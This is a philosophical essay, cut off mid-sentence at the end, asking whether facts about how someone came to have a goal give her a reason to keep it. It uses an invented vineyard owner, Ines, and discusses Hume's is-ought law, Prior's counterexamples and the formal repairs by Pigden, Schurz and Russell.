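# From the Origin of a Goal to Reasons for Keeping It: The Bridge Principles Required

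## From how a goal arose to whether to keep it

A bridge principle is a general premise that connects a plain description of the world to a conclusion about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. Arguments from the history of a goal need one. Historians or psychologists could in principle settle the factual question of whether a person got a goal from her upbringing, a command, natural selection or a manipulator, but whether she should keep it is a normative question, about what counts for and against keeping it. Two fields deal with this gap: metaethics, the study of what normative claims mean and what could make them true, and the theory of practical reason, the study of what people have reason to do, want and intend.

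Ines, an invented character, has the problem in a simple form. Her parents brought her up to keep the family's vineyard going, and at forty it is her main goal. A neighbour offers to buy the land. Thinking the offer over, she realises that with other parents she would have wanted something else, and she asks whether the way she came by the goal gives her any reason to keep it. Her history could have run in several ways:

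- Her parents taught her to value the vineyard, over years of ordinary family life.
- A hypnotist implanted the goal without her knowledge.
- She promised her dying father that she would keep the vineyard going, and the goal grew out of the promise.
- An inherited attachment to land, which natural selection favoured in her ancestors, produced it.

The vines, the accounts, the neighbour's offer and Ines's devotion are the same in every version.

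A goal, here, is an end that someone is committed to bringing about for its own sake. If Ines cared about the vineyard only for the income, she could settle the matter by comparing that income with the neighbour's price. A goal is also more than a wish. Raz (2005) points out in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that people want many things they never make their ends, because they are too lazy to try, think they have no chance, or think the thing unworthy of them. Having a sizeable end involves a range of lasting attitudes, beliefs and dispositions.

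### The missing premise

Ines might reason like this:

1. My parents brought me up to have the goal of keeping the vineyard going.
2. If someone's parents brought her up to have a goal, she has a reason to keep it.
3. So I have a reason to keep my goal.

In conversation, most people would leave out line 2. "My parents raised me to this" sounds like a complete answer, and a listener who shares the family feeling will supply line 2 without noticing. But line 1 is only an origin fact, a purely descriptive statement of how an agent came to have a goal. Ines's brother, who thinks she should sell, rejects line 2 but can agree with all of line 1.

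Suppose he replaces line 2 with the premise that if someone's parents brought her up to have a goal, she has a reason to drop it. Line 1 is unchanged, but the argument now leads to the opposite conclusion. So the goal's origin doesn't settle whether she has a reason to keep it or drop it, and any normative weight the conclusion has comes from line 2. (The general thesis that descriptive premises alone never entail a normative conclusion is called Hume's law.) Such a premise is easy to state but harder to defend without assuming the conclusion.

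### Reasons that explain and reasons that favour

Part of the trouble is the word "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three uses of it. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting a certain way. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, and an explanatory reason is whatever explains what she did. All three differ when Othello kills Desdemona. His motivating reason, that she has been unfaithful, is false. The explanatory reason, that he believes she has been unfaithful, is true. There is no normative reason for the killing, since she is innocent and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway.

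Ines's upbringing is an explanatory reason for her having the goal. It need not be one of her motivating reasons, since at work in the vineyard she thinks about frost and rootstock and hardly ever about her parents. She wants to know whether it is a normative reason, one that favours keeping the goal. One fact can be a reason of more than one kind. The fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity, for example, may both favour the tax and motivate the chancellor who introduces it, whereas a profit for her husband's low-sugar drinks company may motivate her without favouring the tax at all. So nothing so far rules out that an upbringing both explains a goal and favours keeping it. But showing that it favours keeping the goal takes a separate argument, and a more detailed explanation of how the goal arose does not provide it.

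The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in the North American communist movement and kept the egalitarian convictions it gave him. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he grants that his upbringing explains why he has them, but adds that being raised to a belief "is no reason for believing it". When he writes that people believe something because of their upbringing, he means that upbringing explains why they hold this belief rather than a rival one. They may still have grounds for the belief and may have examined them. Similarly, her parents' influence may fully explain why Ines is devoted to vines when a schoolfriend is devoted to boats, but she may still have plenty to say in favour of vines.

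An explanation of why people follow a tradition can also be mistaken for a reason to favour it. Samuel Scheffler's essay "The Normativity of Tradition" offers reasons why people might choose to act on purely traditional grounds. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, argues that these reasons need supplementing before they can justify valuing a tradition for its own sake. Ines could recognise herself in everything Scheffler describes and still have to ask whether his reasons justify valuing a tradition in that way.

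### Adopting, keeping and pursuing

To adopt a goal is to come to have it, to keep it is to continue having it, and to pursue it is to act to achieve it while one has it. Ines is asking whether to keep her goal. She adopted it long ago, and in the versions with the hypnotist and the inherited attachment, she never decided to adopt it.

Keeping a goal and pursuing it usually go together, but a reason for one may not be a reason for the other. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and nobody has to drink the toxin to earn it. The offer therefore seems to give a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink. The puzzle is whether anyone could form the intention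 on these terms. Ines could be in a similar position if a great-aunt's will left her a sum on condition that she is still devoted to the vineyard on her fiftieth birthday, whatever she does with the land afterwards.

Reasons can also favour doing the work without favouring keeping the goal. If Ines sells the vineyard, gives up the goal and takes a job pruning for the new owner, her wages are a reason to do exactly the same winter work she does now. The promise may be similar, since she promised her father to keep the vineyard going, and it seems she could do that without still holding the goal. A bridge principle that doesn't specify whether it concerns keeping a goal or acting on it can look stronger than it is, because cases that support one reading get counted in favour of the other.

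### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

Line 3 of the argument claims only that Ines has a reason. In practice people slide between that and three other claims, and each of the four needs different support:

- Ines ought to keep the goal.
- She has some reason to keep it.
- She may keep it.
- It would be irrational of her to drop it.

The reasons in question are pro tanto, meaning that each has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. The encyclopedia uses the example of telling a joke. That the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment weighs more, one ought not to tell the joke, though its being funny is still a reason to tell it. If neither reason outweighs the other, one may either tell the joke or keep quiet.

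Raz's example of three films shows how much "ought", "has reason" and "may" can differ. There is a reason to see each film, but there is time for only one. The case for A is no better and no worse than the case for B, and both are better choices than C. One may see A, but it is not true that one ought to, because one may see B instead. One ought not to choose C, even though there is a reason to see it. If Ines's goal is like C, her upbringing could give her a genuine reason to keep it, but she should still sell. If it is like A, she may keep it or give it up.

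Permission to keep a goal requires less support from its origin than any stronger conclusion does. Ines is free to keep her goal if there is no decisive reason against it, so a bridge principle need not supply a reason in its favour. The goal need not even be the best one open to her, if the common view that people may often do less than the best is right. An argument that shows only that her upbringing doesn't count against the goal therefore establishes that she may keep it, and people who think it vindicates the goal are drawing a stronger conclusion than it supports.

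What someone ought to do can also vary with how much the speaker takes into account. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping the light switch at home will badly burn the neighbour, through a coincidence nobody could foresee. One ought not to flip it given all the facts, but one may given what one knows. Philosophers disagree about whether facts a person doesn't know bear on what she ought to do, and this disagreement matters for Ines if the hypnotist left no trace. If only facts within her reach count, his work makes no difference to what she ought to do until she hears of it, whereas if all facts count, it made a difference from the start, provided a goal's origin makes any difference at all.

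Calling a goal "irrational to drop" makes a different kind of claim, about how a person's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to do, given her other attitudes, from what she has reason to do. A madman who is set on starting a nuclear war and knows which button will start it is in a way coherent when he intends to press it. But on any theory that ties reasons to what is actually valuable, he presumably ought not to intend that.

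False beliefs can also make what is rational differ from what someone has reason to do, without any madness. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. If Ines wrongly came to believe that a blight had killed her vines for good, it could be rational for her to give up the goal even though every reason for keeping it remained. Conversely, if she firmly believes that she ought to keep the vineyard and drops it anyway, she looks irrational even if her belief is mistaken.

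Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, leaves open whether there is always a reason to do what rationality requires. The same question can be asked about other sources of requirements, such as grammar, law and convention. For example, convention requires people to offer the right hand when they mean to shake hands, but that doesn't settle whether they always have a reason to. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) reported that he could find no satisfactory argument that there is always a reason to do what rationality requires. This doesn't prove that the answer is no, but it does mean that nobody can move from "irrational to drop" to "has reason to keep" without arguing for that step.

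Besides, dropping a goal is probably not irrational in itself. Raz sees nothing inherently wrong with changing course. A habit of doing so every other day is a fault, because it shows indecision and makes a person less effective at whatever she takes up. But that criticism does not apply to Ines, who has wanted one thing for most of her life.

### Principles that support and principles that undermine

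Line 2 of Ines's argument is a supporting principle, which treats a goal's origin as a reason to keep the goal. An undermining principle treats the origin as removing or weakening such a reason. The hypnotist case immediately brings undermining principles to mind, the promise case supporting ones, and the upbringing case both.

Undermining a reason for keeping a goal doesn't by itself supply a reason for dropping it. Suppose Ines had always thought it a point in the vineyard's favour that she chose it freely. Learning about the hypnotist removes that reason but leaves others, such as the wine the vineyard makes and the people it employs, and these may be enough. Even if she lost every reason for keeping the goal, she would still not have a reason to drop it unless something else supplied one, perhaps what she has to give up for it.

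Rejecting a principle that supports keeping a goal does not in itself provide a reason to drop the goal. Ines may decide that "my parents put it there, so I should keep it" is a bad argument, but she may still have other arguments for keeping the goal. The argument "my parents put it there, so I should drop it" relies on a separate bridge principle that needs its own defence. It could be that neither principle is true and her upbringing is irrelevant, in which case the decision depends on the vineyard's merits and drawbacks.

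Cohen's lecture contains the best-known attempt to draw an undermining conclusion from upbringing, and it states its bridge principles explicitly. He imagines twins separated at birth, one raised a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic, who meet at twenty and realise that each would very probably hold the other's faith if they had swapped places. One premise of his argument is the descriptive claim that such people believe what they do because of how others raised them, without having better grounds than their rivals. The other two premises are normative. The first is that it is not rational to believe one thing rather than another when you know that you lack good reason to. The second is that you lack good reason when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than the other side's. The conclusion that the twins' beliefs are irrational follows only if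 these two premises are included.

Even then, the fact that a belief came from upbringing counts against it less than it seems to. Someone whose parents taught her that the earth is round can admit that flat-earth parents would have taught her otherwise. She need not worry, because she can reasonably say that her grounds are overwhelming. The twins are troubled because neither can point to any such advantage. Cohen writes that coming from upbringing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to conflict with rationality, though he was not sure that his argument was sound. Boot's reply, also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, rejects the argument as fallacious.

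Cohen was writing about beliefs, and his argument does not automatically extend to goals. Presbyterian and Catholic doctrine contradict each other, so his twins cannot both be right where they differ. But if Ines had a twin sister who was raised among boatbuilders and devoted to boats, the two need not disagree, since each could think the other's life well spent. To apply an undermining principle modelled on Cohen's, we would first have to find something the sisters disagree about, most likely a belief underlying the goal. If Ines keeps the vineyard because she thinks a life on this land is better than any life at sea, and her sister thinks the reverse, then Cohen's question about who has the better grounds applies to them too.

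## Why facts about origin do not entail a reason

Hume's law comes from a paragraph in the opening section of Book 3 of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume writes that in every system of morality he had met, the author first reasons in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly moves from "is" to "ought". He thinks this change is easy to miss but very important. He says "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so someone needs to explain how it can be deduced from entirely different relations.

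The law in its modern form is about entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are all true. If descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, then no account of how Ines came to care about the vineyard, however detailed, entails that she ought to keep the goal.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this Hume meant. The step from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife" depends on the meaning of "bachelor" as well as on logic. Some readers take Hume to deny that definitions could connect "is" to "ought" in this way. But Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, points out that Hume himself defines virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. Pigden therefore takes Hume's point to be only about logic. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, thinks Hume makes a claim about what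 we can properly infer and defends it with a claim about reality. If the claim about reality is true, a creator who had settled every non-normative truth would still have to settle the normative ones.

Hume's Law is controversial. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) lists philosophers who have endorsed some form of it and philosophers who have rejected some form of it. Elizabeth Anscombe and Arthur Prior appear on both lists.

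### Prior's dilemma

Prior defended the law in his youth, but in *The autonomy of ethics* (1960) he produced counterexamples to it. The best known begins with a fact about England:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, since an "either ... or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. If the conclusion is normative, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion and the law is false. If the conclusion is descriptive, it can serve as a premise in another valid argument:

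1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Now both premises are descriptive and the conclusion is clearly normative, so the law is false again. It doesn't matter that one premise is untrue, because the law is about what follows from what.

Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, states that the dilemma in the tea example arises whenever "or" joins a moral sentence to a nonmoral sentence whose negation is also nonmoral. To keep the simple law, one would have to hold either that there are no moral sentences or that nonmoral sentences never contradict one another. On the second option, either "Grass is green" or "Grass is not green" would have to be a moral sentence.

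Brown thinks the law is ambiguous. It is false of premises that are each nonmoral on their own, but true of premises that are nonmoral when taken together. "You are either a genius or an idiot" and "You are no genius" are each inoffensive, but together they are offensive. Similarly, the two premises about a tealess England amount to a moral claim only in combination.

Ines can construct arguments like Prior's. Since her parents brought her up to have the goal, it follows that either they did so or she ought to keep it, and also that either they did so or she ought to burn the vines. Another of Prior's examples is closer to her problem. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Ines's version is "My parents brought me up to have this goal, so if people ought to keep the goals their parents brought them up to have, I ought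 to keep mine." This is valid, and its only premise is an origin fact. But her brother can accept the conclusion and still think she should sell, because he rejects the "if" clause. Ines has only moved the bridge principle from the premises into the conclusion, and she still has no support for it.

### Repairing the law

Pigden's repair starts from the sense that the "ought" in the tea argument makes no difference to its validity. He tests this by replacing it. "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" follows from the premise just as well, and so does the version on which all New Zealanders ought not to be shot. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in an argument when replacing it with any other expression of the same grammatical type would leave the argument valid. His version of the law is that "ought" cannot occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a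 valid argument unless it also occurs in the premises. The argument about a tealess England is no exception, since "ought" does occur in its premises. On this account Hume's law is one instance of a general fact about logic, because the same restriction applies to other expressions, such as "hedgehog".

Pigden's proof works only if "ought" is not part of the logical vocabulary, alongside words like "and", "not" and "every". Deontic logics, which are formal systems for reasoning about obligation and permission, treat it as part of that vocabulary. In most of them it is a theorem that nobody ought both to do a thing and not to do it, and a theorem follows from any premises, including purely factual ones. Pigden responds that there is no genuine logic of "ought". Orestes, for example, had a duty to kill Clytemnestra because she murdered his father and a duty to spare her because she was his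 mother. Even if no such dilemmas exist, the theorem does not hold in virtue of meaning if we can conceive of one.

Gerhard Schurz took the other side in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997). He treated "ought" as a logical operator that attaches to whole sentences, as "necessarily" does, and asked what could follow from ought-free premises in a wide range of deontic logics. He also formally defined a bridge principle as one in which at least one schematic letter, a letter that can stand for any sentence, occurs both inside and outside the scope of an "ought". An example is "If it ought to be that A, then it is possible that A", where only the first A is inside the scope of the "ought". Line 2 of Ines's argument has much the same shape if we put it in terms of "ought": whatever A is, if your parents brought you up to have A as a goal, you ought to keep A as a goal. But Schurz was interested in principles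 that might count as truths of logic, while line 2 only has to be true.

Schurz proved that in logics without bridge principles, any "ought" in a conclusion drawn from ought-free premises is "ought-irrelevant". This means that we can replace the predicates under the "ought" with any others, even their opposites, and the argument will still be valid. Pigden's example is the sentence "if it is necessary that power corrupts, we ought to eschew power", which does not follow from any consistent set of ought-free premises. If it did, so would "if it is necessary that power corrupts, we ought not to eschew power". Ines's brother reversed her conclusion by swapping one bridge principle for another. Schurz's result implies that without any bridge principle, if Ines could derive a conclusion in favour of keeping the goal from her upbringing alone, she could also derive one in favour of dropping it.

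Russell's repair concerns what makes sentences true, so she doesn't need a list of normative words. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, one of which is actual and some of which are "superb", or ideal. A ought to be the case if it holds at every ideal world, and it is permissible if it holds at some ideal world. A sentence is normative if, in at least one model, we can turn it from true to false just by changing which worlds are ideal. Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however we change which worlds are ideal.

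Suppose the premises are true in some model, and changing which worlds are ideal makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

Prior's tea argument falls under the "unless" clause. Whenever tea-drinking is common in England, the "either ... or" sentence is true, whichever worlds are ideal. The clause isn't needed for the argument about a tealess England. Whether its premises are all true depends on which worlds are ideal, so taken together they are not descriptive.

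The clause covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. Descriptive premises remain true no matter which worlds are ideal, so any conclusion they entail remains true as well. The theorem therefore identifies what these valid arguments have in common, but it doesn't settle in advance which arguments are valid. We still have to check whether the facts about a goal's origin guarantee the conclusion no matter which worlds are ideal.

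Russell's definition also corrects a fault in an earlier version of the law, which she published with Greg Restall in 2010. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected that on their definitions "Every citizen ought to vote" was neither normative nor descriptive, so their law did not apply to it. The fault would matter here because line 2 of Ines's argument, that everyone with a certain upbringing ought to do a certain thing, is a sentence of this type. Such sentences can follow from facts in a useless way. "No one is a citizen" entails that every citizen ought to vote, but Vranas notes that it also entails that every citizen ought to murder. Likewise, if no parents had ever brought anyone up to have a goal, line 2 would be true, and so would her brother's opposite principle. This doesn't help Ines, because her parents did bring her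 up to have one.

In a November 2025 review of Russell's 2023 book, *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) assesses all three repairs, including his own. He concedes that his approach fails if "ought" is a logical expression. He finds Schurz's solution too narrow because it doesn't extend to related laws, such as the law that particular premises never entail a universal conclusion. Russell gives a single proof for the whole family of laws, and Pigden thinks she has overcome the technical problems of the 2010 version. He calls the book brilliant, which carries some weight because he proposed a rival solution, but he also has criticisms that he leaves for later.

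### A two-world model for Ines

Imagine that there are only two possible worlds, with exactly the same history up to today. Ines keeps her goal in one and drops it in the other. Let the world where she keeps it be the actual one. At least one world has to be ideal, which leaves three possibilities:

| Sentence | Only the "keeps" world is ideal | Only the "drops" world is ideal | Both worlds are ideal |
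|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's parents brought her up to have the goal | True | True | True |
| Ines ought to keep the goal | True | False | False |
| Ines ought to drop the goal | False | True | False |
| Ines may keep the goal | True | False | True |

The sentence about Ines's upbringing is true in all three columns because its truth depends only on what happened in the actual world. But "Ines ought to keep the goal" becomes false when the ideal world changes from the one where she keeps the goal to the one where she drops it. The fact about her upbringing therefore does not entail that she ought to keep the goal. The "unless" clause does not apply, because both worlds are possible given her history.

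It makes no difference if we add more history, such as the hypnotist, the promise to Ines's father, or the whole evolution of human attachment to land. As long as the added facts are purely descriptive and compatible with both keeping and dropping the goal, we can change which world is ideal, as before. Undermining arguments fail for the same reason. "A hypnotist implanted the goal" does not entail that Ines ought to drop it, because that conclusion is false whenever the only ideal world is the one where she keeps it.

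Someone might object that the model begs the question by letting the norms vary while the facts stay fixed. Fine (2018), in *Truthmaking and the is–ought gap*, raises this objection to Singer's version of the law, arguing that it presupposes that normative facts are independent of descriptive ones, which someone who rejects the law would dispute. Fine also proves that the simple law is equivalent to a principle of independence, on which any possible descriptive claim is compatible with any possible normative one. If upbringing does create a duty to keep one's goals, then perhaps the middle column of the table describes something impossible.

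But the model shows only that the logic of "ought" does not exclude the middle column. People who exclude it on other grounds need to state those grounds, and one possible ground, that parents' teaching creates duties, is a bridge principle.

### When facts do entail an "ought"

There are a few exceptions, and the most important involves the principle that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that, given this principle, the fact that someone cannot do a thing entails that it is not the case that she ought to do it. If the hypnotist left Ines unable to drop her goal, then it is not the case that she ought to drop it. Russell accepts that the argument is valid and places it under her "unless" clause. There is no possible world in which Ines drops the goal, so she does not drop it in any of the ideal ones.

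Ines's inability settles the normative question here, not the origin of her goal. If a blow to the head had fixed the goal in her mind just as firmly, the same conclusion would follow.

According to Pigden, Schurz found that the most plausible bridge principles that might hold by logic or meaning alone were "ought implies can" and the principle that whatever must be the case ought to be the case. Schurz added both to his logics and proved that the new inferences from "is" to "ought" are all practically trivial. If the facts entail that something ought to be the case, they also entail that it is the case. With the two principles, "Ines cannot drop the goal" does entail that she ought to keep it, but it also entails that she keeps it. If she can still keep or drop the goal, the principles don't give her a duty to do either.

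Pigden doubts that even "ought implies can" is true by meaning, since Luther and Calvin rejected it. Other attempts to derive an "ought" from facts, including John Searle's derivation of an obligation from the facts of a promise and the appeal to words for things with a function, also depend on how much the meaning of a word can establish. Singer retells an example of the difficulty that Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. Let "to flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. Then "Lauren is in front of children" entails "Lauren ought not to flurg". But Lauren cannot tell which acts are flurgings until she knows what one ought not to do in front of children, which is what she would want to find out.

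### What the results leave open

Hume's law does not show that values are not facts. We cannot logically derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, but nobody infers that hedgehogs lie outside the natural world. In his review, Pigden makes the same point with Russell's other laws. Two of the Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, fled to Russia, but it doesn't follow that all of them did, and Anthony Blunt stayed in Britain. Yet a claim about all members of a group can still be factual. If the gap between "is" and "ought" has essentially the same source as the gap between "some" and "all", the is-ought gap is no evidence that moral judgements merely express feelings or issue prescriptions.

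The law also does not refute naturalism, the view that moral truths need no special moral facts to make them true. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, yet chemists discovered that water is H2O. Similarly, having a reason to keep a goal could in principle turn out to be the same thing as having acquired it in a certain way. But someone would have to argue for that identity, and it would itself be a bridge from the origin to the reason.

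A further objection appeals to supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ normatively without also differing descriptively. If the descriptive facts fix the normative ones, a full statement of the descriptive facts may seem to entail the normative ones. Pigden answers that even if facts of a certain kind necessarily bring a certain norm with them, this is not a truth of logic, so the facts may necessitate the norm without logically entailing it. Supervenience also leaves open whether Ines's history matters. The version of her story with the hypnotist differs descriptively from the version with an ordinary upbringing, so supervenience allows her reasons to differ between the two but doesn't require it.

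Perhaps Ines could reasonably infer that she ought to keep the goal without strictly deducing it. To examine what reasoning can do for someone undecided, Singer imagines Rachel, who hasn't made up her mind about giving to charity. He represents her state of mind as a set of pairs, each combining a way the world might be with a norm she might accept. To decide, she has to discard some of the pairs. But if she already accepts the non-normative premises of a valid argument, all her pairs satisfy those premises and therefore the conclusion, so she discards none and is as undecided as before.

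But discovering that her father made her promise to keep the vineyard may settle the question for Ines if she already accepts the conditional "If I made such a promise, I ought to keep the goal." Singer says a similar conditional plays the role of a bridge principle in Rachel's reasoning.

His proof covers only deductive arguments, in which the conclusion never goes beyond the premises. He leaves open whether similar limits apply to other kinds of inference and thinks we would have to examine them one by one. No general limit could hold for all of them, because anyone could invent a system of inference that permits the step from "Snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". But we have no reason to trust a rule just because we can write it down. Ines could adopt a rule of inferring "I ought to keep this goal" from "My parents gave it to me", but her brother could adopt the opposite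 rule, and they would disagree about which to trust. Generalising from experience wouldn't avoid the problem either. If Ines reasons that most goals people get from loving parents have turned out to be worth keeping, she already relies on judgements about which goals were worth keeping.

Finally, these results mostly concern "ought", whereas Ines first asked whether her upbringing gives her a reason. An upbringing that doesn't entail an "ought" might still entail a weak reason. Pigden's proof holds for any non-logical word, so it extends easily to "reason", as long as we keep the word's normative sense apart from its explanatory one. The extension is less direct for Schurz and Russell, because standard deontic logic rules out conflicting obligations, while pro tanto reasons often conflict.

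Singer's approach is easier to adapt. It requires only that we evaluate normative claims relative to a possible world and a normative standard, and he counts "reason" among the normative terms. If a standard also determines which facts count in favour of what, Ines's upbringing could be a slight reason to keep the goal under one standard and no reason under another, even though her history is the same. If logic permits both standards, her upbringing does not entail that she has even the weakest reason to keep the goal.

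## What a bridge principle must say, and how it can beg the question

Line 2 of Ines's argument is one way of filling in a general template:

*If a goal came to an agent by a process with feature F, the agent has status N towards keeping it.*

In line 2, F is that the agent's parents brought her up to have the goal, and N is having a reason. Her brother's rival principle has the same F, but the reason is to drop the goal rather than keep it. The template leaves other choices open too, and philosophers of logic, who face a similar gap, have set them out best.

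### Bridge principles in logic

Suppose someone believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the street is wet. It follows that the street is wet, but she can see that it is dry. Logic doesn't settle whether she should accept the conclusion or give up one of her premises. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, follows Gilbert Harman in holding that devising a logic and devising a theory of reasoning are separate tasks. To connect them we need what John MacFarlane named a bridge principle, here one that links facts about what follows from what to norms for reasoning.

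MacFarlane classified the candidates by the choices they make:

- The status may be that one ought to have a certain attitude, that one may have it, or that one has a reason to.
- The attitude may be believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it.
- The "ought" may apply to the conclusion alone (if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion), to the premises and the conclusion separately (if you ought to believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion), or to the whole conditional (you ought to be such that, if you believe the premises, you believe the conclusion).
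- The principle may apply whenever the conclusion follows, or only when the person knows that it does.

In classical logic, "Grass is green" implies "The sky is blue or the sky is not blue". Olsen (2011), in *Logic and Normativity*, points out that it seems absurd to say someone ought to believe the claim about the sky because she believes the one about grass. If we require only that she not disbelieve what follows from her beliefs, most of the absurdity disappears, since nobody has to form the pointless belief. Another common repair is to weaken "ought" to "has a reason". Olsen observes that people routinely retreat to this version because they assume nobody will object to it, but the weaker claim still needs support.

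### The same choices for Ines

We can test versions of line 2 on two cases. In one, Ines's back is failing, and ten more years of pruning would cripple her. In the other, a boy's parents raise him to hate the family next door and to make driving them out of the village his goal.

| Principle about goals that people's parents brought them up to have | Ines's failing back | The boy's hatred |
|---|---|---|
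| One ought to keep such a goal | False | False |
| One has some reason to keep it | Survives, since her health can outweigh the reason | Doubtful |
| One may keep it | Survives, if people may make large sacrifices for their goals | False |
| People normally have some reason to keep such goals | Survives | Survives, if the boy is an exception |
| This origin is not in itself a reason to drop the goal | Survives | Survives, since the objection to the goal is what it would do to the neighbours |

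The last principle is easy to defend, but it gives Ines no reason to keep her goal.

The table also distinguishes two ways in which a principle can be less than strict. A pro tanto principle can hold without exception, because everyone it covers has some reason, however slight. A principle about what is normally so allows that some people have no such reason. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) compares moral principles to sentences like "Tigers are striped", which albino tigers do not refute, and concludes that such principles are not suited to determining the moral status of particular actions. Ines could accept the "normally" principle and still not know whether her own case was normal. The principle can still be useful, since Leibowitz argues in *Scientific Explanation and Moral Explanation* that scientists are comfortable with explanations that are not deductions, and that moral explanations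 need not rest on exceptionless principles either. But for her argument to be valid, Ines has to add the premise that she is not an exception.

The difference between keeping a goal and pursuing it matters here too. It is much easier to defend the principle that people have a reason to do what they promised than the principle that they have a reason to keep a goal that grew out of a promise.

Whether the "ought" applies to a whole conditional or only to its consequent matters less for origins than it does in logic. If the "ought" applies to the whole of "if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion", a person can comply by giving up a premise. But suppose it applies to the whole of "if Ines's parents brought her up to have the goal, she keeps it". Ines can't change her upbringing, so she can comply only by keeping the goal.

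The hardest choice is which feature of the goal's origin the principle should start from. Ines's parents taught her to value the vineyard over many years, told her stories about it, needed an heir, and began when she was too young to object. A supporter of line 2 has to explain why one of these features counts and the others don't. The feature could even be something that didn't happen. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, points out that defenders of logic's authority over reasoning had looked for principles that start from valid arguments and neglected those that start from invalid ones. Similarly, a principle about goals could start from the fact that nobody ever gave Ines a chance to refuse hers.

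### A dilemma about the feature

Whatever F is, it is either purely descriptive or partly normative, and each option causes trouble.

If F is purely descriptive, counterexamples are easy to find, and the boy is one. Adding more description to F doesn't exclude him, because patient and affectionate parents can teach a child to hate. A supporter of line 2 could accept that the boy has a slight reason to keep his goal, which the harm to the neighbours always outweighs. But then the boy would lose something of value if he came to like them, and it is hard to see what. The supporter could instead exclude goals of harming people. That exception concerns what the goal is rather than where it came from, and to choose any others, she would have to ask which goals are worth keeping.

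None of this proves that every principle with a descriptive F is false. The utilitarian principle that an action is required if and only if it maximises happiness has a descriptive condition, and it remains a serious candidate. Someone might find a descriptive feature of upbringings that gives the right result in every case, but they would then have to show that the history still contributes something once the principle includes all the exceptions about content.

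If F is partly normative, as in "her parents legitimately taught it to her", the boy is no longer a counterexample. The principle may well be true, but before Ines can apply it to her history, we have to make a normative judgment about whether the teaching was legitimate. There is a parallel in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic*, a principle that starts from a norm about the premises is plausible only if the norm it yields for the conclusion is no stronger. It would be odd if merely having a reason to believe something meant that I ought to believe its consequences.

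Even then, a normative F may not be enough. Parents might teach their daughter to love a dictator because informers question children at school. They would have an excellent reason to teach her this, but once she is grown up and living abroad, she may have no reason to keep the goal of serving him. "Legitimately taught" describes the parents' conduct, whereas Ines wants to know about her own goal. We could close this gap by taking "legitimately" to mean that the goal was worth having and still is. The principle would then be safe, but only because the goal's worth would supply the reason to keep it. Ines would have the same reason to keep an equally worthwhile goal from a hypnotist.

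Some normative features do depend on history. Suppose children have a right not to have their parents close off every other way of life to them. Ines would have to look into her past to learn whether her parents respected this right. But she would also need an argument that the right exists and another that it bears on her goal now. If her parents violated it, she has a complaint against them, but that alone is not a reason to give up the vines.

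### The variation test

Because of her upbringing, Ines knows how to prune, has friends nearby, and would hurt her mother by selling. Any of these may be a reason to keep the goal, but they are facts about her present situation. The variation test is a way to find out whether the origin itself matters. It involves changing only the history of the goal, with everything about her present situation held fixed, and checking whether her reasons change.

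The fact that a goal's origin is in the past doesn't rule it out as a reason for keeping the goal now. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations* (2020), Fogal and Risberg distinguish two questions about why a barn is red. That someone painted it yesterday helps to explain what caused it to be red. What makes it red now is a present fact, such as its being crimson, and they call historical facts irrelevant to this second question. Perhaps reasons are similar, and only present facts can give Ines a reason now. But Fogal and Risberg also count present facts about the past as present facts, and it is true of Ines today that she once made a promise. We therefore have to look at each case.

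Whether Ines got her goal of keeping the vineyard going from an ordinary upbringing or from the hypnotist, the wine is equally good and the staff need work just as much. Someone who looks only at the vineyard's merits will find the same reasons in both cases, but someone who thinks it matters whether a goal is one's own may not. Ines might also have promised her father to keep the vineyard going, or only seem to remember promising. Many people would judge that she has a reason in the first case that she merely believes she has in the second, so the comparison can favour one origin over another.

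The comparison takes some care:

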